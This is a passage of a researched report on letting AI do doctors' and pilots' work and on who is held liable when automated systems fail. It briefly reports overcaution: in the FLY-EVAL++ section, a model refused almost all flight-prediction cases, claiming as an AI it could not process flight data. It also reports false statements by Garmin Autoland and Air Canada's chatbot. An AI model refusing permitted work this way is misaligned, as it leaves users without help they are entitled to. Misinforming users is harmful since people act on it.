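The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the trial only after the service was live. At a meeting in March 2026 its chair, Alan Smith, said he was afraid that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Members also worried about liability. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told them that individual doctors could not opt out, because patients choose whether to use the service. An AI may therefore extend a prescription that a doctor had meant to review.

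On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, in which somebody has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check whether the drug still works. Without this review, patients can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce answered that doctors were reviewing every renewal, so the trial already met the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law expects of a professional. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch. The department also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting, and invited the board to help review the data.

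The state's main answer was right about the first phase but did not address the objection to the system renewing drugs without a doctor, which is the purpose of the whole trial. The board's argument was also incomplete, because it described how a careful doctor handles a renewal, whereas the state's memorandum describes hurried approvals from a queue. If hurried approvals are common, an AI that asks every patient about side effects might be more thorough than the doctors. Figures on how often doctors catch a problem at renewal would do much to settle the question, but neither side produced any.

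The board had a stronger case on consultation. The experts who reviewed the drug list before launch had removed several medicines but left in flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the list, the office proposed removing flecainide. It also proposed that the AI ask anyone taking a blood thinner about unusual bruising, blood in the urine and recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and refer them to a doctor if any answer was yes. Flecainide is now off the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

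Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. Two of the other three are public members, but both were present on May 21 when the board unanimously ratified the letter, according to Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). A special meeting on AI followed in June. Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day record that one member, James Sutton, complained that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this". The board and the office have since set up a joint working group, which meets regularly and sees new proposals before the state approves them.

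### Federal law

Utah can suspend only its own rules. Federal law also governs who may prescribe and which medical devices a company may sell, and it technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

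Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, set out the open questions in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). If the software is a medical device, it may have needed the FDA's permission before the trial began. It is also unclear whether an AI may prescribe or only a licensed human can. Utah puts a doctor's name on every AI prescription, which helps with the second question because the state can say that a licensed practitioner still issues the order. In the later phases, though, that doctor may never have looked at the case.

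An agency's decision not to intervene protects a company much less than a rule would. The FDA could later decide to intervene, and Doctronic remains subject to all federal law under its contract. A firm offering the service nationally would take that risk in every state.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Nolla Health announced approval for what it called the first AI to issue initial prescriptions. Adults in Utah upload photographs of their face to the company's app and answer questions. The system then diagnoses mild or moderate acne and chooses a cream or gel. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month.

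According to Nolla, the system can only select from a list of treatments approved in advance. An image classifier with fixed rules could also do this, so the trial may not be evidence about language models. The restriction does limit the damage a mistake can do, because the system could choose the wrong treatment but couldn't invent a dose, as a language model writing freely could. The list includes tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin. It excludes all oral drugs, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne medicine that causes birth defects. The system must also turn away or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

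ASCO AI in Oncology reports that a doctor will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system will prescribe alone and a doctor will review its decisions daily. After that, doctors will check a sample every week until the trial ends on October 5, 2027. The state's FAQ describes stricter checks at first and looser ones later. It requires two independent doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage, then weekly reviews, then a monthly check of at least 10%. To leave the first stage, the system needs at least 95% agreement with doctors and must have turned away every case it should have.

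Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, so it starts only just above the pass mark. The requirement to miss no excluded patient is more demanding, but a system with a perfect record over all 600 patients in the first two stages could still miss one in 200 in the long run.

The state treats first prescriptions as riskier than renewals because the AI also has to make the diagnosis. The added step does make an error more likely, but the wrong acne cream usually only irritates the skin, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. The expected harm may well be lower for an AI that diagnoses acne than for one that only renews what a doctor chose. The worst case for Nolla is probably a patient whose blemish is actually an early skin cancer, and 600 patients are too few to show how often the system would miss that.

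Utah has other health trials under way or in preparation. Axios reports that the state's agreements cover some dental diagnoses and a youth therapy programme on trial in schools. August AI, which will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor exercises for women, had not started in early October. In its slides to the medical board, the office asked for help evaluating about 40 further proposals and listed possible permanent arrangements to follow the sandbox. In one, an AI would need a licence, as a doctor does, after an evaluation by the FDA and a "digital residency" under state supervision.

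## Taking a pilot out of the airliner cockpit

Utah plans to withdraw its doctors in stages, and aircraft manufacturers want to do something similar with pilots. They propose letting one of an airliner's two pilots sleep during part of the cruise, which could eventually lead to airliners with a single pilot. Both cockpit plans rely on conventional control software rather than a language model, and an LLM that took over a pilot's work would have to be at least as safe as that software.

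In today's crews, one pilot flies the aircraft or manages the autopilot while the other monitors. The monitoring pilot usually handles the radio, reads out checklists and looks for mistakes, such as a wrong altitude entered into the autopilot. Each pilot also watches the other for signs of illness or exhaustion. Many airliners once carried a flight engineer too, until a US presidential task force accepted two-person crews for new jets in 1981.

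The autopilot already does most of the steering. It holds the speed and altitude, follows the route the pilots have entered, and can land in fog at suitably equipped airports. The pilots still decide whether a smell of smoke justifies diverting to another airport. The autopilot can also disconnect when its sensors give conflicting readings, and the pilots then have to fly by hand in conditions the autopilot could not handle.

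### One pilot awake in cruise

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both plans with EU research money. Dutch and German aerospace centres reviewed the literature, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the plan for one pilot to rest, known as extended minimum-crew operations, in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. In the version they tested, the resting pilot is away from the cockpit for two and a half hours, including time to wake up properly and hear a briefing. The other pilot stays strapped in with the autopilot on and wakes the colleague if something goes wrong.

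On the longest flights, airlines now carry three or four pilots so that two can always be at the controls. Manufacturers want to reduce that number, but Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit, assuming Europe's limits on pilots' working hours stay as they are. To save money, airlines would probably need regulators to relax those limits as well.

The most obvious hazard is that the pilot at the controls collapses while the other is asleep. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that detects every form of incapacitation, and the sensors they reviewed were less accurate than a co-pilot, who can see a colleague sweating and ask what is wrong. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but a collapse would then go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average.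 Cargo flights may have no attendants.

Waking the second pilot doesn't immediately restore a full crew. Research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The proposed procedure therefore keeps the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed period. Most pilots in one of the simulator experiments had trouble following the procedure, and several called it unrealistic in an emergency. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

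The pilot left on duty while the other rests may struggle to stay awake. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. Two-pilot crews have this problem too, since many pilots in the survey had fallen asleep in flight or seen a colleague do so. The plan would also give pilots more chances to rest, but the study could not establish whether they would be less tired overall.

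Flying alone also means no second pilot is there to cross-check decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Software can catch some predictable errors, such as entering an impossible altitude. Checking whether an airport is a sensible choice for a sick passenger in bad weather is much harder to automate.

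Some of the results favoured the manufacturers. Lone pilots in the fatigue experiment rated their workload as comfortable, and crews who had just ended a solo period handled an engine fire as well as crews who had been together throughout. But few crews took part, and the experiment didn't test the worst case, because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not conclude that the plan is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems work. It is still reasonable to make the manufacturers prove their case, because two-pilot flying already has a very good safety record.

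### One pilot for the whole flight

The companion study, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), considered airliners with only one pilot on board. Incapacitation is far more dangerous on these flights because there is no second pilot to wake. Between 1980 and 1989, American accident investigators recorded 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. They recorded 32 cases on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Accident records probably miss lone pilots who felt ill and recovered, but the contrast is still large.

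Complete incapacitation is rare. Rutten and colleagues cite a rate of 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours from a study of American airline pilots. Subtle incapacitation seems to be much more common. Pilots in the researchers' own survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define the term, so this figure probably includes ordinary tiredness, and pilots who had seen a case may have been more likely to answer.

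The study considered several replacements for the second pilot. Flight attendants could be trained to land the aircraft, but they would have to stay in practice, and one would have to be on every flight. A pilot on the ground could help several aircraft at once, but only while the radio link worked and nobody had hacked it. Giving each aircraft its own ground pilot would avoid dividing that pilot's attention, but it would save almost no money. The remaining option is more automation on board. Since the only pilot could collapse during take-off or landing, the automation would have to take over almost instantly, choose an airport and land there.

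A single-pilot airliner therefore has to be able to fly without a pilot. The pilot would be on board mainly to make decisions that nobody foresaw, after hours of watching a system that seldom needs intervention. Rutten and colleagues warn that researchers know little about how well people make decisions after such a sudden jump in workload. Pilots who rarely fly by hand may also lose the skill, as the Polish endoscopists may have lost some of theirs.

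AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA wanted more research and new technology before going further. EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* reports that EASA has since called single-pilot airliners "not foreseeable in the next decade". Airbus replied that it foresees a well-rested human pilot in command, which could mean a crew of one or two. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, now cites the study against reduced crews, and ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* reports that other aviation workers have joined the pilots' campaign.

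### The end of an American exemption

The United States has four decades of experience letting one pilot fly jets designed for two. In 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first exempted some older Cessna Citation business jets from the requirement for a second pilot. It ended the exemptions in September 2026 for reasons unrelated to automation. The decision affects roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

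The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives training and accidents as its main reasons. A pilot could fly alone only after special training and a flight check. When the FAA began a detailed review in 2024, it found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of simulator and falsified checks. In one category of training provider, 13 of the 14 exemption holders lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. The providers also had no continuing contact with the pilots they had approved, so those pilots might never learn that an exemption had lapsed.

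The FAA found that over 18 years these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of lighter Citations. The lighter jets also had only one pilot, so the comparison can't show how much a second pilot helps. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft rather than per hour flown, which would exaggerate the danger if the heavier jets fly more. A month later, the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, described the comparison differently, saying that the single-pilot flights had more than twice the accident record of *two-pilot* flights, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). If the FAA has data for that claim, it would be much better evidence of how much a second pilot helps. Business aviation groups have asked the agency to release its data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*), and Bedford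 has agreed to keep talking.

The failure of oversight is easier to establish, and it matters for other schemes that relax a rule subject to conditions. The FAA granted the first exemption partly to collect data, which is also a purpose of Utah's sandbox, but it found widespread breaches of the conditions only when it looked closely 40 years later.

### One failure in a billion hours

To certify an airliner, engineers list the ways each system can fail and classify them by their consequences. The worst, called catastrophic failures, would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people on board. The FAA and EASA expect each such failure to occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours.

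Regulators derived this figure from the accident record of earlier airliners. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators then assumed that a new design might have around 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate such a rate. A test fleet of 100 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 3,400 years to accumulate them.

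Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the rates of the parts. If a component fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup does too, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. This method works for pumps and wires, which wear out at measurable rates, but not for identical copies of a program, because they share the same bugs and one situation can trigger a bug in all of them at once.

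Regulators therefore look at how a company wrote and checked its software. The usual standard, DO-178C, is strictest for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They must also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes functions that nobody asked for.

The tests must also cover the program's logic. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled the lever. Testers must show that changing either condition alone changes the result, which here takes at least three tests. Much of this work is checked by reviewers who did not write the code.

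None of this measures a failure rate, so the claim that such software meets the one-in-a-billion target rests partly on engineering judgement and past experience. The claim also depends on analysing the hazards correctly, and the analysis for the Boeing 737 MAX was badly wrong. But the method lets an engineer say what each part of a program is for and how it was tested.

### Why an LLM does not fit this method

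A developer can write a requirement for an LLM, such as "never recommend a descent below the safe altitude", but can't trace it to the part of the model that carries it out. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and no engineer assigned any of them to that rule. The code that runs the model is short and repetitive, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. A few prompts might execute nearly all of it, which would satisfy a code coverage test but show almost nothing about what the model will do with the next prompt.

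Language models are also harder to test than instruments. Engineers can specify the range of an airspeed sensor and test its limits, but they can't list every message that a controller, passenger or mechanic might send to a model. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction could change whether an agent succeeded. A developer could freeze the model and make it always choose the most probable next word, so that the same input nearly always gave the same output. That would make errors easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't show which inputs cause them.

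A backup language model helps less than a backup pump because two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. Even models from different companies were trained on much of the same text. Engineers would need evidence that the models fail independently before multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often they would fail together.

A more promising approach is to put conventional software between the model and the controls. This software could block any command that would stall the aircraft or fly it into a mountain, and engineers could certify it by the usual method without certifying the LLM to the same level. However, it would protect only against dangers that engineers can define in advance. The model could still make a bad decision using commands that are individually safe, such as diverting to an airport with no hospital nearby or carrying on when it should have turned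 back. Such judgements are the main reason for keeping a human on board.

### What the regulators allow

EASA and the FAA accept that the traditional software method doesn't suit machine learning, and both have begun to develop an alternative. In 2024 EASA issued guidance that divides AI systems into three levels. At level 1 the system assists a human, at level 2 the human and the system work as a team, and at level 3 the system acts with much more autonomy. The guidance covers only the first two levels. Instead of a trace from requirement to code, EASA asks developers to justify their training data, show that the model performs well on cases outside that data, and explain the model's outputs to users.

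In November 2025 EASA proposed formal rules based on this approach. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

The FAA's roadmap for AI safety, also from 2024, is a plan for developing such rules, starting with low-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and would need different methods. It tells engineers to treat AI as a tool, not a person, so that responsibility stays with humans. Neither regulator's document offers a way to approve an LLM as an airliner's pilot, though both are more compatible with a model that helps a human crew.

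### Garmin Autoland

However, regulators have certified a system that lands an aircraft with nobody flying it. Garmin introduced the system, Autoland, in 2019, and the FAA approved it on three small aircraft in 2020, according to King Air Magazine. Autoland is not an LLM. When a passenger presses a button or the pilot stops responding, it picks an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

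AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes Garmin Autoland's first real emergency, on December 20, 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency systems switched on automatically and took the aircraft to an airport near Denver. The pilots could have taken over, but they left the system on because they were in cloud and ice above mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. They watched it and were ready to fly by hand if it malfunctioned.

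Autoland radioed controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, which was false. Its designers had assumed it would be needed only when nobody could fly. The error did no harm, but it shows that conventional software can also give false information without qualification when a situation doesn't match its designers' assumptions. The cause is much easier to find than it would be in an LLM.

Autoland also depends on controllers and other pilots to clear the way. It broadcasts messages but doesn't follow a controller's instructions, so the tower offered it any runway and told another pilot that the airport was closed. That is reasonable for one emergency, but a busy airport could not operate if every arriving airliner behaved this way.

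*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) lists only one recorded use in a real emergency so far. One success proves almost nothing statistically, because a system that failed 95% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first use. Regulators still continue to approve Autoland, most recently on the PC-12 Pro, a single-engine turboprop (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). Their confidence has to come from analysis and from tests done before any emergency, and those tests are manageable because the task is narrow.

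Using the system only in emergencies also greatly reduces how reliable it has to be. At the rate Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots become incapacitated 45 times in a billion flight hours. To keep the resulting crashes to one in a billion hours, Autoland could fail in

10⁻⁹ ÷ (4.5 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 1 in 45

activations. By the rule of three, about 135 successful landings would be enough to show this. For pilots aged 55 to 65, Rutten and colleagues give a risk of sudden, complete incapacitation of about one in a million. If that means per flight hour, the system could fail only once in 1,000 activations, and showing it would take about 3,000 landings. Either number is feasible with simulators and test flights. The calculation is simplified, since Autoland must also not switch itself on at a dangerous moment, and the safety targets for small aircraft are less strict than for airliners. But it explains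 how an emergency system can be good enough to save a pilot's passengers without being nearly good enough to replace the pilot.

### LLMs in simulators and on a drone

Published experiments with LLMs in aviation are still far removed from flying an airliner. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), language models controlled a real drone inside a cage. Each model had to take off, hover, roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, move one metre that way and land. Models from five companies each did this with two autopilot programs. Each of the ten combinations took between one and four attempts to succeed, for a total of 20 attempts. Half of those attempts failed, if the researchers stopped each combination at its first success. A sixth model succeeded on its fifth attempt.

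The autopilot kept the drone stable, and the LLM only gave it directions. An airliner would probably split the work in a similar way, so the design is realistic even though the task is tiny. A success rate of about half is acceptable in a cage, where the researchers can try again.

Other tests measure how well models predict an aircraft's movements, which a pilot does constantly. *PilotBench* (2026) tests whether models can do this while following instructions and respecting safety limits. In *FLY-EVAL++* (2026), a model receives data on a flight and must predict its future state by filling in 45 required fields. One model, QVQ-72B-Preview, answered only 2.7% of the cases. In a typical refusal, it wrote that as an AI assistant it could not process real flight data. Scoring only the answers would have hidden these refusals, and in a cockpit a refusal at the wrong moment could be as dangerous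 as a wrong number. QVQ-72B-Preview dates from 2024, and current models may well refuse less often.

An LLM that advises pilots is closer to what the regulators have in mind. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes an LLM connected to the X-Plane flight simulator. It receives live flight data and weather, searches the aircraft's manuals and shows its recommendations in a window, while the pilot keeps control. Professional pilots tried it in an initial evaluation. Searching the manuals should reduce invented procedures, but the legal research tools made errors even when they had the right documents, and a pilot with an engine on fire has less time to check than a lawyer does. Researchers could test whether such an adviser makes flying safer by planting wrong advice in simulated emergencies, as Qazi and colleagues did with doctors, and counting how often the crew follows it.

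## Who was held responsible when automated systems failed

American aviation rules hold pilots legally responsible for a flight even while software is flying it, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out. If no human is in charge, responsibility must fall elsewhere or, as Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004), perhaps on nobody. Four failures between 2018 and 2022 raised the questions of who should pay and who was to blame. Only one involved conversational software, an airline's chatbot, and none clearly involved an LLM, but an LLM working unsupervised as a lawyer or doctor would raise the same questions.

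### When nobody has control

According to Matthias, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently. For ordinary machines, this makes either the user or the manufacturer responsible. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user could have expected that.

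A machine that keeps learning upsets this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The building's owner did nothing unusual. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias says there is a responsibility gap (called the accountability gap in the case against unattended systems) because nobody had enough control over what the machine did to be fairly blamed for it.

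Matthias's closest example to an AI doctor is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it err toward false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. When it tells a healthy person they have cancer, he thinks the programmer has done everything possible and is not to blame. An expert could check each result and accept responsibility for it, but Matthias notes that nobody would need the program if such experts were available.

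Matthias's argument applies less clearly to most LLMs than to the lift. Developers usually stop changing a model before they release it, so they can test the same version that customers will use. They can't predict every answer, but they can estimate how often the answers will be wrong. The argument then depends on whether a company can foresee enough to be held responsible if it knows that about one prescription in 10,000 will be dangerous but not which one. The law has often treated that much foresight as enough to require compensation. American courts, for example, make a bottler pay for the rare bottle that explodes, however careful the factory was.

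People who have been harmed want payment, but they may also want the culprit punished or stripped of a licence, an explanation of what happened, and a correction so that it doesn't happen to anyone else. A company can meet one of these demands and ignore the rest, so each is worth asking about separately.

### Uber's test car

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

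The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. By the time it recognised that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, and had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking. Vasquez was looking down until the last second.

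Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days of her death, on terms that neither side disclosed, according to *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018). The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

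The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and phone records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work message. The investigators also found that Uber had made such lapses more likely. A few months earlier, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in about ten months, yet it rarely checked the videos from inside the cars. Vasquez had also completed the same route 73 times, and people stop watching a system after long experience of it working.

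All four demands got some response. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash, much as a licensing board might suspend a doctor. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, it had switched Volvo's automatic braking back on, restored the second operator and begun monitoring operators' attention in real time. The public got a detailed account because the NTSB investigates accidents to explain them, not to assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Nobody has a comparable duty to investigate a bad legal brief or a wrong prescription.

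### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. When an automated system fails, people often blame a human who had only partial control of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of a summary from EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers.

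The Uber crash fits the pattern even though Vasquez was partly to blame. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. But the executives who removed the second operator had more control over the risk than Vasquez did, and they faced no charges.

The same worry applies whenever a human signs off on more AI decisions than they can properly check. It would apply strongly to a doctor who must approve a renewal every thirty seconds, but less to the lawyers punished for invented citations, who had plenty of time to look up the cases. An unattended system has no operator to take the blame, so it must fall on either the company or the customer.

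### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a control program called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was conventional software that did not use machine learning. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that a crew would recognise the fault within seconds and follow an existing checklist.

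In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. About a fifth went to a fund for the victims' families, and most of the rest went to airlines. Families also brought civil claims. Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot, with misleading the regulator about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's board had dismissed the chief executive, who left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. The government later accused Boeing of breaking the 2021 agreement but then made a new deal with the company. A judge criticised that deal but dismissed the criminal case in November 2025.

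American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing made a thorough correction, rewriting MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once per event. Investigators in several countries explained what had gone wrong. Of the four demands, punishment of individuals was the least satisfied. Matthias's argument doesn't explain why, since people at Boeing had chosen to rely on one sensor and could have chosen differently. So many people were involved in the decision that it was hard to prove a crime against any of them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it existed before computers.

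The crumple zone idea partly fits this case. Some commentators blamed the dead pilots before investigators had finished, and Forkner's lawyers called him a scapegoat for more senior people.

### Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

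Air Canada told a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's statements. In February 2024 the tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

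Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot took place in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been an LLM. The tribunal could make the airline pay compensation without knowing why the chatbot had made the error, but Moffatt never got an explanation. The case was small, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, though the reasoning would extend easily to a law firm or clinic whose software misinforms a client.

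### Tesla's Autopilot

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

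McGee settled with the victims. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement and went to trial. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The $42.6 million was Tesla's third of about $129 million in total compensation. Few drivers could pay the remaining $86 million, so dividing the blame can leave victims without full compensation even when a court identifies everyone at fault.

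The jury had to decide whether Tesla should have prevented a misuse it warned drivers against. The plaintiffs said the car lacked three safety features: a limit on the roads where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed by business groups in support of Tesla's appeal, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the driver, McGee, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safeguards. It argues that companies will stop offering new safety technology if juries punish them for not offering more of it.

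That could happen if courts ignored how a company sells its product. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* argues that McGee trusted the car because Tesla's marketing had encouraged him to. A company has a weaker case for blaming an inattentive driver if it told customers they didn't need to pay attention. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would cut Tesla's total from $243 million to about $170 million. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending.

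McGee had more control than Elish's crumple zone implies, and the jury gave him two thirds of the blame. The case better illustrates the value of a trial. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it, and Electrek reports that the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations. Settlements end that kind of inquiry. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that in September Tesla confidentially settled a case over a Model S that hit a fire engine and killed its driver. The plaintiffs presumably got money, but the public will hear much less about what went wrong.

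### Is the gap an illusion?

In each of these cases, a company had made a choice before anyone was harmed. This supports philosophers who think responsibility gaps are rare or don't exist. Some argue that there is usually too much responsibility rather than too little, since the developer, the company that used the system and the regulator that allowed it all made decisions that led to the harm. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Besides blaming someone, people can demand answers or insist on changes to the system.

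Matthias accepts some of this, writing that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a risky machine without advertising its dangers. The difficult case is a company that tested its system properly, warned everybody and put it into use because it would prevent more deaths than it caused. When that system kills someone, the company is responsible for taking a risk, but the risk was reasonable. None of the four incidents involved such a company. They show that companies often blame technology or its users for their own carelessness, but they are poor evidence about what happens when a company has been careful.

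Some deaths in medicine are already nobody's fault, such as those from a known but rare side effect of a drug that a doctor was right to prescribe. Replacing doctors with LLMs would add another kind. If a tired doctor overlooks an allergy in the notes, the patient's family can blame the doctor, but if an LLM that usually notices allergies overlooks the same one, perhaps nobody was careless. Even if the LLM makes this error half as often, some families who could have blamed a doctor will have nobody to blame. The replies to the accountability gap don't resolve this problem, but it matters only if blame has value apart from the harm it prevents.

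Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs someone, and a doctor who has to give the last intensive care bed to one of two patients may carry the guilt for years. Letting a machine choose could spare people that guilt. The argument is much weaker for ordinary mistakes, such as a missed allergy, where there was a right answer. It also gives companies a reason to describe their mistakes as tragic choices.

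### Paying without finding fault

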